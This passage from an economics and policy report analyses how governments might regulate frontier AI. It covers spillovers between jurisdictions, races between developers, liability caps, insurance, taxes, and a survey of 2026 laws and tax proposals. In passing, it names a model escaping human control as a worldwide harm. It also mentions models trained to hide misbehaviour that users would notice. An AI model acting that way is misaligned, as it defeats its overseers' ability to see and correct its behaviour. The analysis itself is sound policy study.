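Some pollution is purely local, such as a town's refuse. Environmental quality in jurisdiction *i*, *Q*ᵢ, then depends only on that jurisdiction's own emissions, *e*ᵢ, so *Q*ᵢ = *g*(*e*ᵢ). An AI example is a city police force that arrests the wrong person after a faulty facial recognition match. The city's voters bear the harm and can change the rules for police use of the technology.

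Climate change is the opposite extreme. Quality in every jurisdiction depends only on the world total *E*, so *Q*ᵢ = *f*(*E*). A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, though the same total harms some places more than others. A pandemic started with a model's help would be similar, because the victims could be anywhere. A model's escape from human control would also be similar.

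Oates thinks the most common case is harm that partly spills over, like acid rain. Here *Q*ᵢ = *h*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), so it matters who emits as well as how much. Fraud with cloned voices probably fits this case, since it works best on people who speak the language the criminals chose. So does a cyberattack on one country's bank that also hits its trading partners.

Oates favors local rules for local harm and a central rule for worldwide harm, but is less sure what to do about spillovers between jurisdictions. A uniform standard is usually wrong, as it was for drinking water. A Pigouvian tax is awkward too, because the central government would have to set different rates for different sources or pay each local government a different subsidy. Oates also describes simulations by List and Mason in which separate local standards do better than one central standard if the jurisdictions differ significantly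 and initial pollution isn't too high.

One AI model can cause all three kinds of harm, so no single level of government is the right one for AI as a whole. No central government exists to set the rule for worldwide harm.

### Why governments acting alone provide too little safety

Suppose the world has five equal jurisdictions. Each unit of safety is worth 20 to each jurisdiction, or 100 in total, wherever a developer provides it. Providing *q* units costs a jurisdiction ½ × 10*q*², so the marginal cost is 10*q*.

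If the five jurisdictions act together, each provides 10 units of safety, the level at which 10*q* = 100. If each acts alone, it provides 2 units, the level at which 10*q* = 20. Total safety is then 10 units instead of 50, and each jurisdiction's net benefit is 180 instead of 500.

Choosing between a tax and a standard doesn't help here, because developers would act the same under both. A government acting alone would either tax risk at 20 a unit or require 2 units of safety.

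Larger jurisdictions do provide more. One that bears 40 per cent of the harm gains 40 from each unit, so it provides 4, which is a reason to expect more from the United States, China or the EU than from a small country. But if the other four bear 15 per cent each, they provide only 1.5 each, and the total is still 10. The total rises only if somebody takes account of harm that the jurisdictions previously ignored, as when two of the five form a bloc and each counts the other's benefit as its own.

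| Members of the bloc | Units from each member | Total units | Net benefit per member | Net benefit per outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 10 | – | 180 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 200 | 260 |
| 3 | 6 | 22 | 260 | 420 |
| 4 | 8 | 34 | 360 | 660 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 | – |

Everyone gains as the bloc grows, but outsiders always gain more than members. A member of a bloc of four gets 360 but would get 420 if it left and the other three stayed. In a bloc of all five, a member gets 500 but would get 660 by leaving. The largest stable bloc has three members, and even then a member would lose nothing by leaving. A bigger bloc therefore needs some way to penalize leaving, such as closing members' markets to untested models.

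The example assumes that every jurisdiction has developers to regulate, but most countries would suffer from a catastrophe without being able to prevent one. Suppose only two of the five have developers. Acting alone, these two provide 4 units of safety between them. The other three can't provide any themselves, but they could pay for more. A third unit would cost a host jurisdiction 25 and bring it 20, so a payment of just over 5 would be enough to persuade it, and the three paying jurisdictions would together gain 60. Oates mentions that such bargaining can sometimes solve a spillover problem. However, it would be politically awkward for poorer countries to pay rich ones to test their own products, and each of the three would prefer the other two to pay.

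### How the risks from several developers add up

In the free-rider example, a unit of safety does the same good whoever provides it. That assumption is roughly right if every developer could cause a disaster by itself and each risk is small, but it can be badly wrong if the danger comes only from whichever developer gets to the most powerful system first.

Jensen and colleagues consider both possibilities. If two developers have independent risks *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance of a disaster is

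1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂).

If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the developers win with probabilities *w*₁ and *w*₂, the chance is

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂.

Suppose the leading developer has a 2 per cent risk and a 70 per cent chance of winning, while its foreign rival has a 10 per cent risk. The leader's government passes a rule that halves the leader's risk but slows the leader down, cutting its chance of winning to 50 per cent.

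| Chance of a disaster | Either developer can cause one | Only the winner can cause one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rule | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| After the rule | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| If the leader moves abroad and its risk rises to 10% | 19.0% | 10.0% |

If the risks are independent, the rule makes the world safer unless the leader moves to another jurisdiction, because the rival is equally dangerous with or without the rule. If only the winner's risk matters, the rule makes the world less safe even though the leader stays and obeys it. The rule reduces the harm expected if the leader wins, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose to a rival that is ten times as dangerous.

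Strict rules can still reduce the danger in a race that only one developer can win. The rule in the example would do so if the leader's chance of winning stayed above about 62 per cent. If the rival's risk were also 2 per cent, the rule would lower the total risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent. People who argue against regulation because of a foreign rival therefore need to show both that the rule would greatly reduce the lead and that the rival is much more dangerous, but they often defend only the first claim.

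The case for subsidies also depends on how risks add up. Jensen and colleagues' result on raising everyone's compute price holds either way, but their argument for subsidising a much more careful developer fails when the risks are independent, probably because a careless rival is still dangerous after it has lost.

Treating the two developers' risks as independent is also an assumption. If both train their models in the same way, the same flaw may appear in both. In the extreme case, the rival would also have had a disaster in every situation that makes up the leader's 2 per cent. The total risk is then 10 per cent, and halving the leader's risk does not reduce it.

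To find out which case is closer to true, governments would need to know when disasters are likely to happen. Model theft and training accidents can happen to a developer in fifth place, so evidence of serious incidents at trailing developers would support adding the risks up. The other case holds only if the first developer to finish gains enough power to stop the rest. Governments would also have to measure how many months a rule delays a developer, how many months separate it from its rival, and how dangerous the rival is. They could estimate the delay and the gap from past releases, but they could learn the rival's risk only by inspecting a foreign company.

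### When the firm can't pay for the harm

Liability has an advantage over other price instruments, since nobody has to estimate the risk beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when firms know more about the risks than regulators do, and that it saves the cost of supervising firms that never cause harm. It works badly when the firm can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

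In the opening example, a month of testing cost the developer $10 million, saved it $4 million and saved everyone else $20 million in expected harm. Suppose the $20 million comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $200 billion of harm. If the developer has assets of $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the expected cost of liability is only $5 million. The testing now saves it $9 million and still costs $10 million, so it skips the testing. The developer would need assets of at least $60 billion for the savings to cover the cost of testing.

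Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, liability also gives it no reason to make a catastrophe smaller. A firm with less than $200 billion in assets would save nothing by reducing the harm from $2 trillion to $200 billion. Borders make this worse, because a court can easily seize only the assets in its own country, and a developer may have many customers there but little property. The very worst outcomes might leave no court to hear a claim.

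Guerreiro and colleagues show that a cap on what firms can pay can lead a developer to release a model that is too dangerous to release, even when the developer and the regulator agree about the danger. Suppose a model is worth 10 to each user and has an even chance of doing no harm or doing 30 of harm per user. The expected harm is 15, so nobody should release it. But if the developer can never pay more than it earned from sales, it will pay either nothing or 10 per user, an average of 5. It therefore expects to make 5 per user and releases the model.

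The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has published a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill also responds to developers' use of contracts to pass liability to the companies that adapt or deploy their models. Closing these gaps in liability would bring the expected payment closer to the most the developer can afford, but wouldn't raise that limit. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues for strict liability because a single failure could do more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. If so, victims have a strong claim to whatever the developer owns, but the threat of losing those assets is still too weak a deterrent.

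### Insurance and penalties for near misses

One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance. If the law required $200 billion of cover and insurers judged the risk correctly, running the test would cut a developer's premium by $20 million, so the developer would run it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this with the discounts car insurers offer to encourage safe driving. Insurers could similarly tie AI premiums to safety standards and certification. Compulsory cover would also guarantee victims some minimum payment.

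Insurers can't work out a premium for an AI catastrophe as they do for car accidents, because they don't have millions of past cases to draw on and a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. If insurers would cover only $50 billion, the premium would reflect only that much harm, and the developer would still not have to account for anything beyond it. Compulsory insurance looks much more promising for harms in the millions or low billions.

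Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another remedy in 2024. Courts would award extra damages when an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, so the developer would in effect pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened.

Suppose the flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident with $50 million of harm. The small accident is then 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. The developer could pay only $50 billion after a catastrophe, which leaves $150 billion of harm uncovered. A court could add a hundredth of that, $1.5 billion, to the damages for each small accident. The developer could afford this, and its expected liability would then equal the expected harm.

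Courts would find this hard to do. The extra award is 30 times the harm from the accident, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate how many small accidents occur for each catastrophe. And a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, for example by training a model not to misbehave in ways that users notice.

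A similar obstacle appears in theoretical work on liability. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model semi-autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, which can cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can be worthwhile because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy, even when it also reduces their research.

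A well-designed liability rule can achieve the efficient result if the research reduces the AI's risks in general, but no liability rule can if the research targets the extreme risk. Chen and Hua add in the version published in 2026 that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case. This is probably because a high charge for ordinary accidents rewards research that prevents them, whether or not it also prevents catastrophes, but doesn't reward research that prevents only catastrophes. Weil's extra damages would have the same weakness. A better braking system might reduce both kinds of risk, but work on keeping a highly capable model under human control might not prevent any ordinary accidents.

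### Charging before the harm

A tax collected in advance avoids the problem of firms that can't pay, because it charges for expected harm rather than actual harm. The developer can easily pay a $20 million tax up front, even though it couldn't pay $200 billion after a catastrophe.

Guerreiro and colleagues model how far this works. Suppose an AI model is worth 10 per user and has an expected harm of 15. If the regulator charges a tax of 15 in advance, the developer can pay only the 10 it earns. That leaves it with nothing, so it has no reason to release the AI model. The cap on payment matters only when the expected harm exceeds what users would pay, and in those cases the regulator wants to keep the AI model off the market anyway.

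Testing is the exception, because under the tax the developer tests on too many people. Testing on one more user is a net loss to society of 5, but it costs the developer nothing once the tax has taken all its revenue from that user, and the developer still gains from whatever the test reveals. A legal maximum on the size of the test still works, since it doesn't depend on what the developer can pay.

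The larger difficulty is setting the tax rate. To charge $20 million, the government has to know that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If it thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, it will charge $2 million, and the developer will skip the test. Relying on liability instead of a tax in advance would avoid the need for this estimate, but it would collect too little.

A safety standard also relies on penalties, though much smaller ones. Skipping the test saves the developer $6 million, so the expected fine only has to exceed that amount. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine just over $12 million is enough, however large the catastrophe could be. The government still needs some estimate of the risk to decide whether to require the test, but it doesn't need that estimate to set the fine.

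### Waiting when a disaster can't be undone

Some catastrophes are permanent, which gives governments a reason to delay a technology even if they expect it to do more good than harm.

Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for five years, with a 10 per cent chance that it also does 300 of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth 50 − 30 = 20 on average, which is better than banning it for good. But if a year of research would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting is better still. Waiting forgoes the first year's benefits of 10, but the government then releases the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 on average.

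Now suppose the harm stops when people stop using the technology, and a year of use causes 30 in harm if the technology is dangerous. The government can release it immediately and withdraw it after a year if it proves dangerous. The expected value of doing this is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 43, so there is no reason to wait.

In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the risk of a disaster over time, which Guerreiro and colleagues explain creates a reason to delay. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, since some sectors should wait longer than others.

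Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with another article by Gans, in which people learn about the harm only by using the technology. Learning can then justify faster adoption, if adoption is reversible. The two articles disagree less than they seem to, because how fast to adopt depends on whether governments can learn about the technology without releasing it and whether they can withdraw it afterward. Laboratory evaluations fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, while the slow effects of chatbots on their users fit Gans's.

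A government could delay release with a standard that bans it until the evidence improves, or with a tax that starts high and falls as the evidence comes in. The ban is simpler because the government doesn't know how high the tax would have to start to stop every developer.

Neither a standard nor a tax does much good against a worldwide harm if another country goes ahead. The country that waits loses a year of benefits and still faces the disaster. It may learn something from the other country's experience, but that could be too late if the harm is permanent.

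### Whether the estimates are good enough

Sceptics reply that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to set either a tax or a limit. Regulators have no past AI catastrophes to count, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds or more. A regulator who multiplies a guess about the probability by a guess about the harm can justify almost any rule. The objection applies to limits too, since a regulator can't be sure where the damage starts to rise steeply.

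The sceptics are right that the estimates can't support a precise tax rate, but a regulator can decide whether to require a particular precaution without a precise estimate. In the example, the month of testing costs $6 million after the developer's own savings, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least a 3 in 100,000 chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. Someone who thinks testing removes a 1 in 10,000 chance and someone who thinks it removes a 1 in 100 chance can agree to require it. A six-month delay that costs $5 billion is much harder to justify, because it would have to remove at least a 1 in 40 chance. The sceptics' objection is therefore stronger against more expensive measures.

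Deciding whether to require the test is harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. A regulator who gives the first group only a 5 per cent chance of being right still gets an average of about 5 in 100,000, which is high enough to require the test. Supporters think this is sensible caution. Sceptics think it lets whoever gives the most alarming estimate decide the policy, and they have a point, since a third group could always say 1 in 10.

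Some economists look for rules that work acceptably even when the regulator knows little. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know how a firm learns about its technology. The policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments. This partly answers the claim that ignorance makes every policy equally arbitrary. The worst-case guarantee covers only ignorance about how firms learn, so the regulator still needs some view of how bad the harm would be.

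Weak estimates also make free riding worse. A jurisdiction that bears a fifth of the harm and counts only that share should require the test only if the chance of a catastrophe is at least 15 in 100,000. The regulator whose average was 5 in 100,000 would therefore not require the test if it counted only that jurisdiction's harm, although it would if it counted the whole world's.

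## Which instruments governments have chosen, and whether they have loosened them

Almost every government that regulates frontier AI has used standards rather than taxes. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to tax training compute or a model's riskiness for safety reasons. The standards are fairly mild. American states mostly ask developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents. The EU also requires developers to test their most powerful models and reduce the risks they find.

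### What the rules require

| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
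| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, and for most duties revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
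| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | September 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in China | Control content; for influential services, also pass a security assessment and register | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |

The American fines are small. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company that the main duties cover, while the EU could fine a developer with revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million. In the opening example, skipping a month of testing saved the developer $6 million, so a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't have changed its decision. (Neither state requires such a test anyway.)

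In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

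California has also considered combining the two instruments by letting developers reduce their liability if they meet a standard. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. But if developers can choose their certifier, a strict certifier loses customers to a lenient one, so the bill might have started a race to the bottom among certifiers.

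The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* mentions an executive order of June 2026 that gives companies the option of federal oversight for their advanced models. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves. The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only damage to its reputation.

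Other state laws mostly concern how people use AI. A Texas law that took effect in 2026, for example, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The law also bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime.

### Whether anyone taxes AI for safety

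*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, robotaxis and other targets. None of the 34 is a tax on model risk or training compute, although a tax on chips or cloud computing would make training more expensive. Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and limiting the power of large companies.

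Other countries seem to have similar aims. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that proposals to tax AI are meant to make up for lost jobs, and that governments have struggled to define what they would tax. South Korea's "robot tax", which Faivre and Cen describe as the first, worked through a tax credit for investment in automation. Researchers have judged it by its effect on employment.

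The closest thing to a tax on training compute falls on foreign developers. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and Trump said the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The charge would make both training and safety research more expensive for Chinese developers.

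In Congress, most proposals are about jobs, electricity or the distribution of wealth.

| Federal proposal | What it would tax | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (House bill) | Tokens or AI revenue | Pay for jobs to offset layoffs |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Sanders) | Half of a company's stock, once | Give the public a share of AI wealth |
| Senator Wyden's draft | Data-centre revenue | Make data centres pay for disrupting communities |
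| Senator Warren's proposal | Data centres' use of energy | Offset power bills and invest in workers |
| Senator Schatz's draft | AI companies' revenue | Support workers who lose their jobs |
| Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Not yet specified | Support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair |
| Clean Cloud Act | Data-centre emissions above a cap | Cut emissions and limit power bills |

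The House bill would charge large AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates would rise with unemployment, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). That makes sense for a jobs programme, but unemployment doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous. The sponsors also want the tax to discourage companies from replacing workers, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), so it is partly a corrective tax, but for job losses rather than unsafe AI.

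Wyden's draft would also take four tax breaks away from data centres. The draft's tax rate is still undecided. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even a "low single-digit rate" could help push total taxes above 100 per cent of profits in some places. A tax on revenue can take a large share of profit when margins are thin. If a data centre makes a profit of 5 on every 100 of revenue, a 3 per cent tax on revenue takes 60 per cent of that profit.

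Senator Bernie Moreno has proposed a federal tax equal to whatever state or local incentives a data centre receives, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). If Ohio gave a company $100 million, the federal government would tax the company $100 million, so Ohio would gain nothing by outbidding its neighbours. This could end the subsidy competition between states, but it wouldn't affect how they compete over safety rules.

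Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, comes closest to addressing safety, though indirectly. It would tax companies in AI and related businesses with gross receipts of at least $200 million, although its term for what it taxes, "systemically important AI activity", suggests risk. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) says a commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the scholars behind the idea, calls for the public to have a voice inside these companies, which the commission could use to demand more testing.

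But ownership would also give the government a reason to be lax, as tax competition does, and with more money at stake. Senator Angus King said it creates a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant 2026, *Government stakes in AI*). If a six-month delay cost a profitable developer $5 billion, the Treasury would lose about $1 billion at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent. If the government also owned half the company, the public would lose about $3 billion in total.

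### Why legislators choose standards

American environmental policy followed the same pattern for decades. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, note that Congress kept passing standards even though economists recommended taxes and tradable permits. They treat legislation as a kind of market, in which firms and other groups demand policies and legislators supply them. A small group with a lot at stake can often get the policies it wants in this market. In the 1980s, US peanut rules cost each consumer $1.23 a year and brought each peanut farmer $11,100, so the farmers had a much stronger reason to lobby.

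James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) that this is because existing firms can profit from a limit. Imagine ten firms that each sell 10 units at a price of 8, which just covers their costs. The government wants total sales to fall from 100 to 80, and at that level customers will pay 10 a unit. If the government limits each firm to 8 units, each makes a profit of 16. If it imposes a tax of 2 a unit, customers still pay 10, but the government collects 160 and the firms make nothing. The firms will lobby for the limit, as long as newcomers can't enter and bring the price back down.

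This explanation doesn't fit the AI laws very well. A developer that publishes a safety plan can still sell as much as it likes, so the rule doesn't push up prices. The American laws also exempt small companies from most duties, whereas a law meant to protect existing firms would burden new ones.

A cap on training compute would fit the theory much better. Established developers would gain if compute became scarce and the government gave out allowances according to past use. Governments have often allocated pollution permits this way. Keohane and colleagues report that auctions covered less than 3 per cent of the permits in the US sulphur dioxide market, and that free allocation can encourage firms to pollute more beforehand to claim a bigger share of the permits. A developer that expected such a cap would have a reason to train more now.

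Developers have disagreed about the laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed it. But a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen Alex Bores, the New York law's Assembly sponsor, as its first target. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

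Differences in developers' compliance costs probably explain this better than a cartel does. A developer that already publishes its safety plan pays little to comply, and the law stops its competitors from quietly abandoning theirs. The developer may also prefer a modest law now to a stricter one later. These reasons apply even if the law doesn't raise the industry's total profits.

Another explanation is that legislators can hide the cost of a standard, which shows up later in companies' prices and budgets, whereas voters can see a tax in the bill. Robert Stavins adds elsewhere that legislators can pass a strict-sounding standard and weaken it with less visible exemptions. That fits New York fairly well, since the governor could announce a landmark safety law after removing its strongest provision.

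But hiding the cost matters less when voters want the tax. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 per cent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Sponsors of AI taxes advertise them, presumably because most voters expect somebody else to pay. Some business leaders would accept them too. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates wants a tax on tokens and robots, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his company would pay a 10 per cent token tax. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they support the proposed taxes.

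Taxes may come later. In the model in *Transitional Politics* (Aidt and Dutta, 2001), voters always want a pollution tax because they receive some of the revenue, while the industry offers politicians money to choose something else. As targets get tighter, the industry cares more about cutting pollution cheaply and starts to accept permits, and perhaps eventually taxes. If new technology makes cleaning up cheaper, the industry has less reason to lobby, and politicians listen more to voters.

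The two developers from the earlier comparison of taxes and uniform standards illustrate how this could happen. Their marginal costs of removing risk are *q* and 3*q*. Suppose permit trading costs them 25 in fees and paperwork. If the government wants them to remove 12 units of risk, equal limits cost them 72 in total and free tradable permits cost 54 plus 25, or 79, so they prefer limits. At 16 units, equal limits cost 128 and permits cost 121, so they prefer permits. They still dislike a tax because they must also pay it on the remaining risk, though that bill eventually shrinks as less risk remains.

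Nobody has set AI targets strict enough to test this. The tax proposals of 2026 came from politicians responding to voters, not from companies that wanted taxes because standards had become expensive. Europe's experience also suggests that a tax might not fall on the harm itself. According to Aidt and Dutta, energy taxes raised 5.18 per cent of tax revenue in the 15 countries then in the EU in 1997, while taxes on pollution raised 0.25 per cent. Governments taxed what they could easily count, much as American legislators now propose to tax tokens and electricity.

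The theory also leaves out the simplest reason for the lack of AI safety taxes, which is that no tax authority can measure a model's risk.

### Passing a tax with a simple majority

In the United States, a tax has a procedural advantage that could change this pattern. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues, so they could pass a tax on AI without any Republican votes but would need at least four to pass a safety standard.

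President Trump could still veto the tax, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So any AI tax before 2029 probably needs his agreement, perhaps as part of a larger deal. Mayer Brown mentions a debt-limit vote in the second half of 2027 and a highway bill that needs over $100 billion in new revenue. The narrower proposals may have a better chance. Senator Mark Warner's plan to deny AI data centres one tax break would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

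The procedure also favours some kinds of tax over others. In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to use it to block state AI laws by denying broadband money to states that regulated AI. According to ABC News' *Senate Republicans revise ban on state AI regulations*, everything in such a bill must deal mainly with the federal budget rather than policy. A token tax that raises billions easily meets that test. A tax on model risk might have more trouble, because senators could object that its real purpose was regulation.

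In 2022 Congress used reconciliation to pass a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities, a corrective tax with a modest effect on the budget. In 2025 a new majority used the same procedure to postpone the charge until 2034. Because 51 Senate votes are enough to pass or remove such a tax, an AI developer might not make a long-term investment in safety in response to one.

A price measure can sometimes pass the ordinary way too. In 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to make data centres that need more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The bill still needs House approval, and it concerns electricity bills, which worry voters in both parties.

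### What a race would look like

If governments were racing to the bottom, a government would tend to loosen its rules soon after a competitor did. It would loosen rules on development more than rules on use, because companies can escape development rules by moving. Governments with many developers would be especially reluctant to regulate, because they would have the most to lose. Officials would talk about firms leaving, and few governments would tighten their rules while others were loosening theirs.

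This evidence can mislead in both directions. A government may loosen a rule because it was badly written, and officials rarely admit giving in to lobbying. A government may also adopt a weaker new rule than it wanted because it fears losing firms, as New York may have done. So the timing and the kind of rule are probably better evidence than the reasons officials give, though those reasons still help.

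### The EU's postponement

The EU's largest retreat has been to postpone duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had entered into force. They moved duties for uses such as screening job applicants from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission's official reason for proposing the delay in November 2025 was that companies had no technical standards to follow and many countries had not yet chosen their regulators. Both claims were true. The European standards bodies had missed their deadlines, and a company can't easily prove that its software meets unfinished requirements.

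But unfinished standards don't explain all of the loosening. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are finished early. The Commission also proposed to give medium-sized companies some of the concessions it had designed for small ones, a change unrelated to the missing standards.

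Lobbying probably played a part. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later. The Commission also said it wanted to cut red tape to make European companies more competitive, and the Trump administration had been criticising EU technology rules all year.

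Fear of losing AI developers explains much less of the EU's delay to its high-risk rules. Those rules apply where people use the AI, so a company that moves to Texas must still follow them when it sells in Germany. Competition between jurisdictions should be more likely to weaken the EU's rules for developers of the most powerful models, but those rules kept their timetable, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The amendments that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI tools for making intimate images without consent.

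A weaker form of competition is still possible, in which European governments fear that strict rules will lead their own companies to adopt AI later than American and Chinese companies do. This fear could weaken the rules even if nobody moved. I still wouldn't call the delay mainly a race, because the missing standards seem to be a strong reason for it, but the other concessions look more like one.

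### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a tax bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House and its allies in Congress failed again when they attached a similar measure to another bill, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. (Lawyers call a federal law that overrides state law "preemption".)

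Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In the table of two governments at the start of this report, this would be like fining whichever government was strict. A state could lose the money even if no company moved away, and a poor rural state that needs broadband might care about the money more than California does.

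In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Under the plan, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", but they could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where companies put data centres (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said 50 different sets of rules threatened America's lead in the AI race.

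So the official reason includes a race against China, but not one among the states. It also includes companies' cost of following many different laws, which would be a problem even if no other country developed AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that large technology companies were increasingly lobbying for a single federal rule. Ideology probably matters too, since the administration prefers lighter regulation in many industries that face no comparable race.

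The economic evidence for overriding state laws is thin. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding them would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

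Members of Congress have since proposed stricter federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would make large developers publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A violation lasting a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, far more than under the Californian law.

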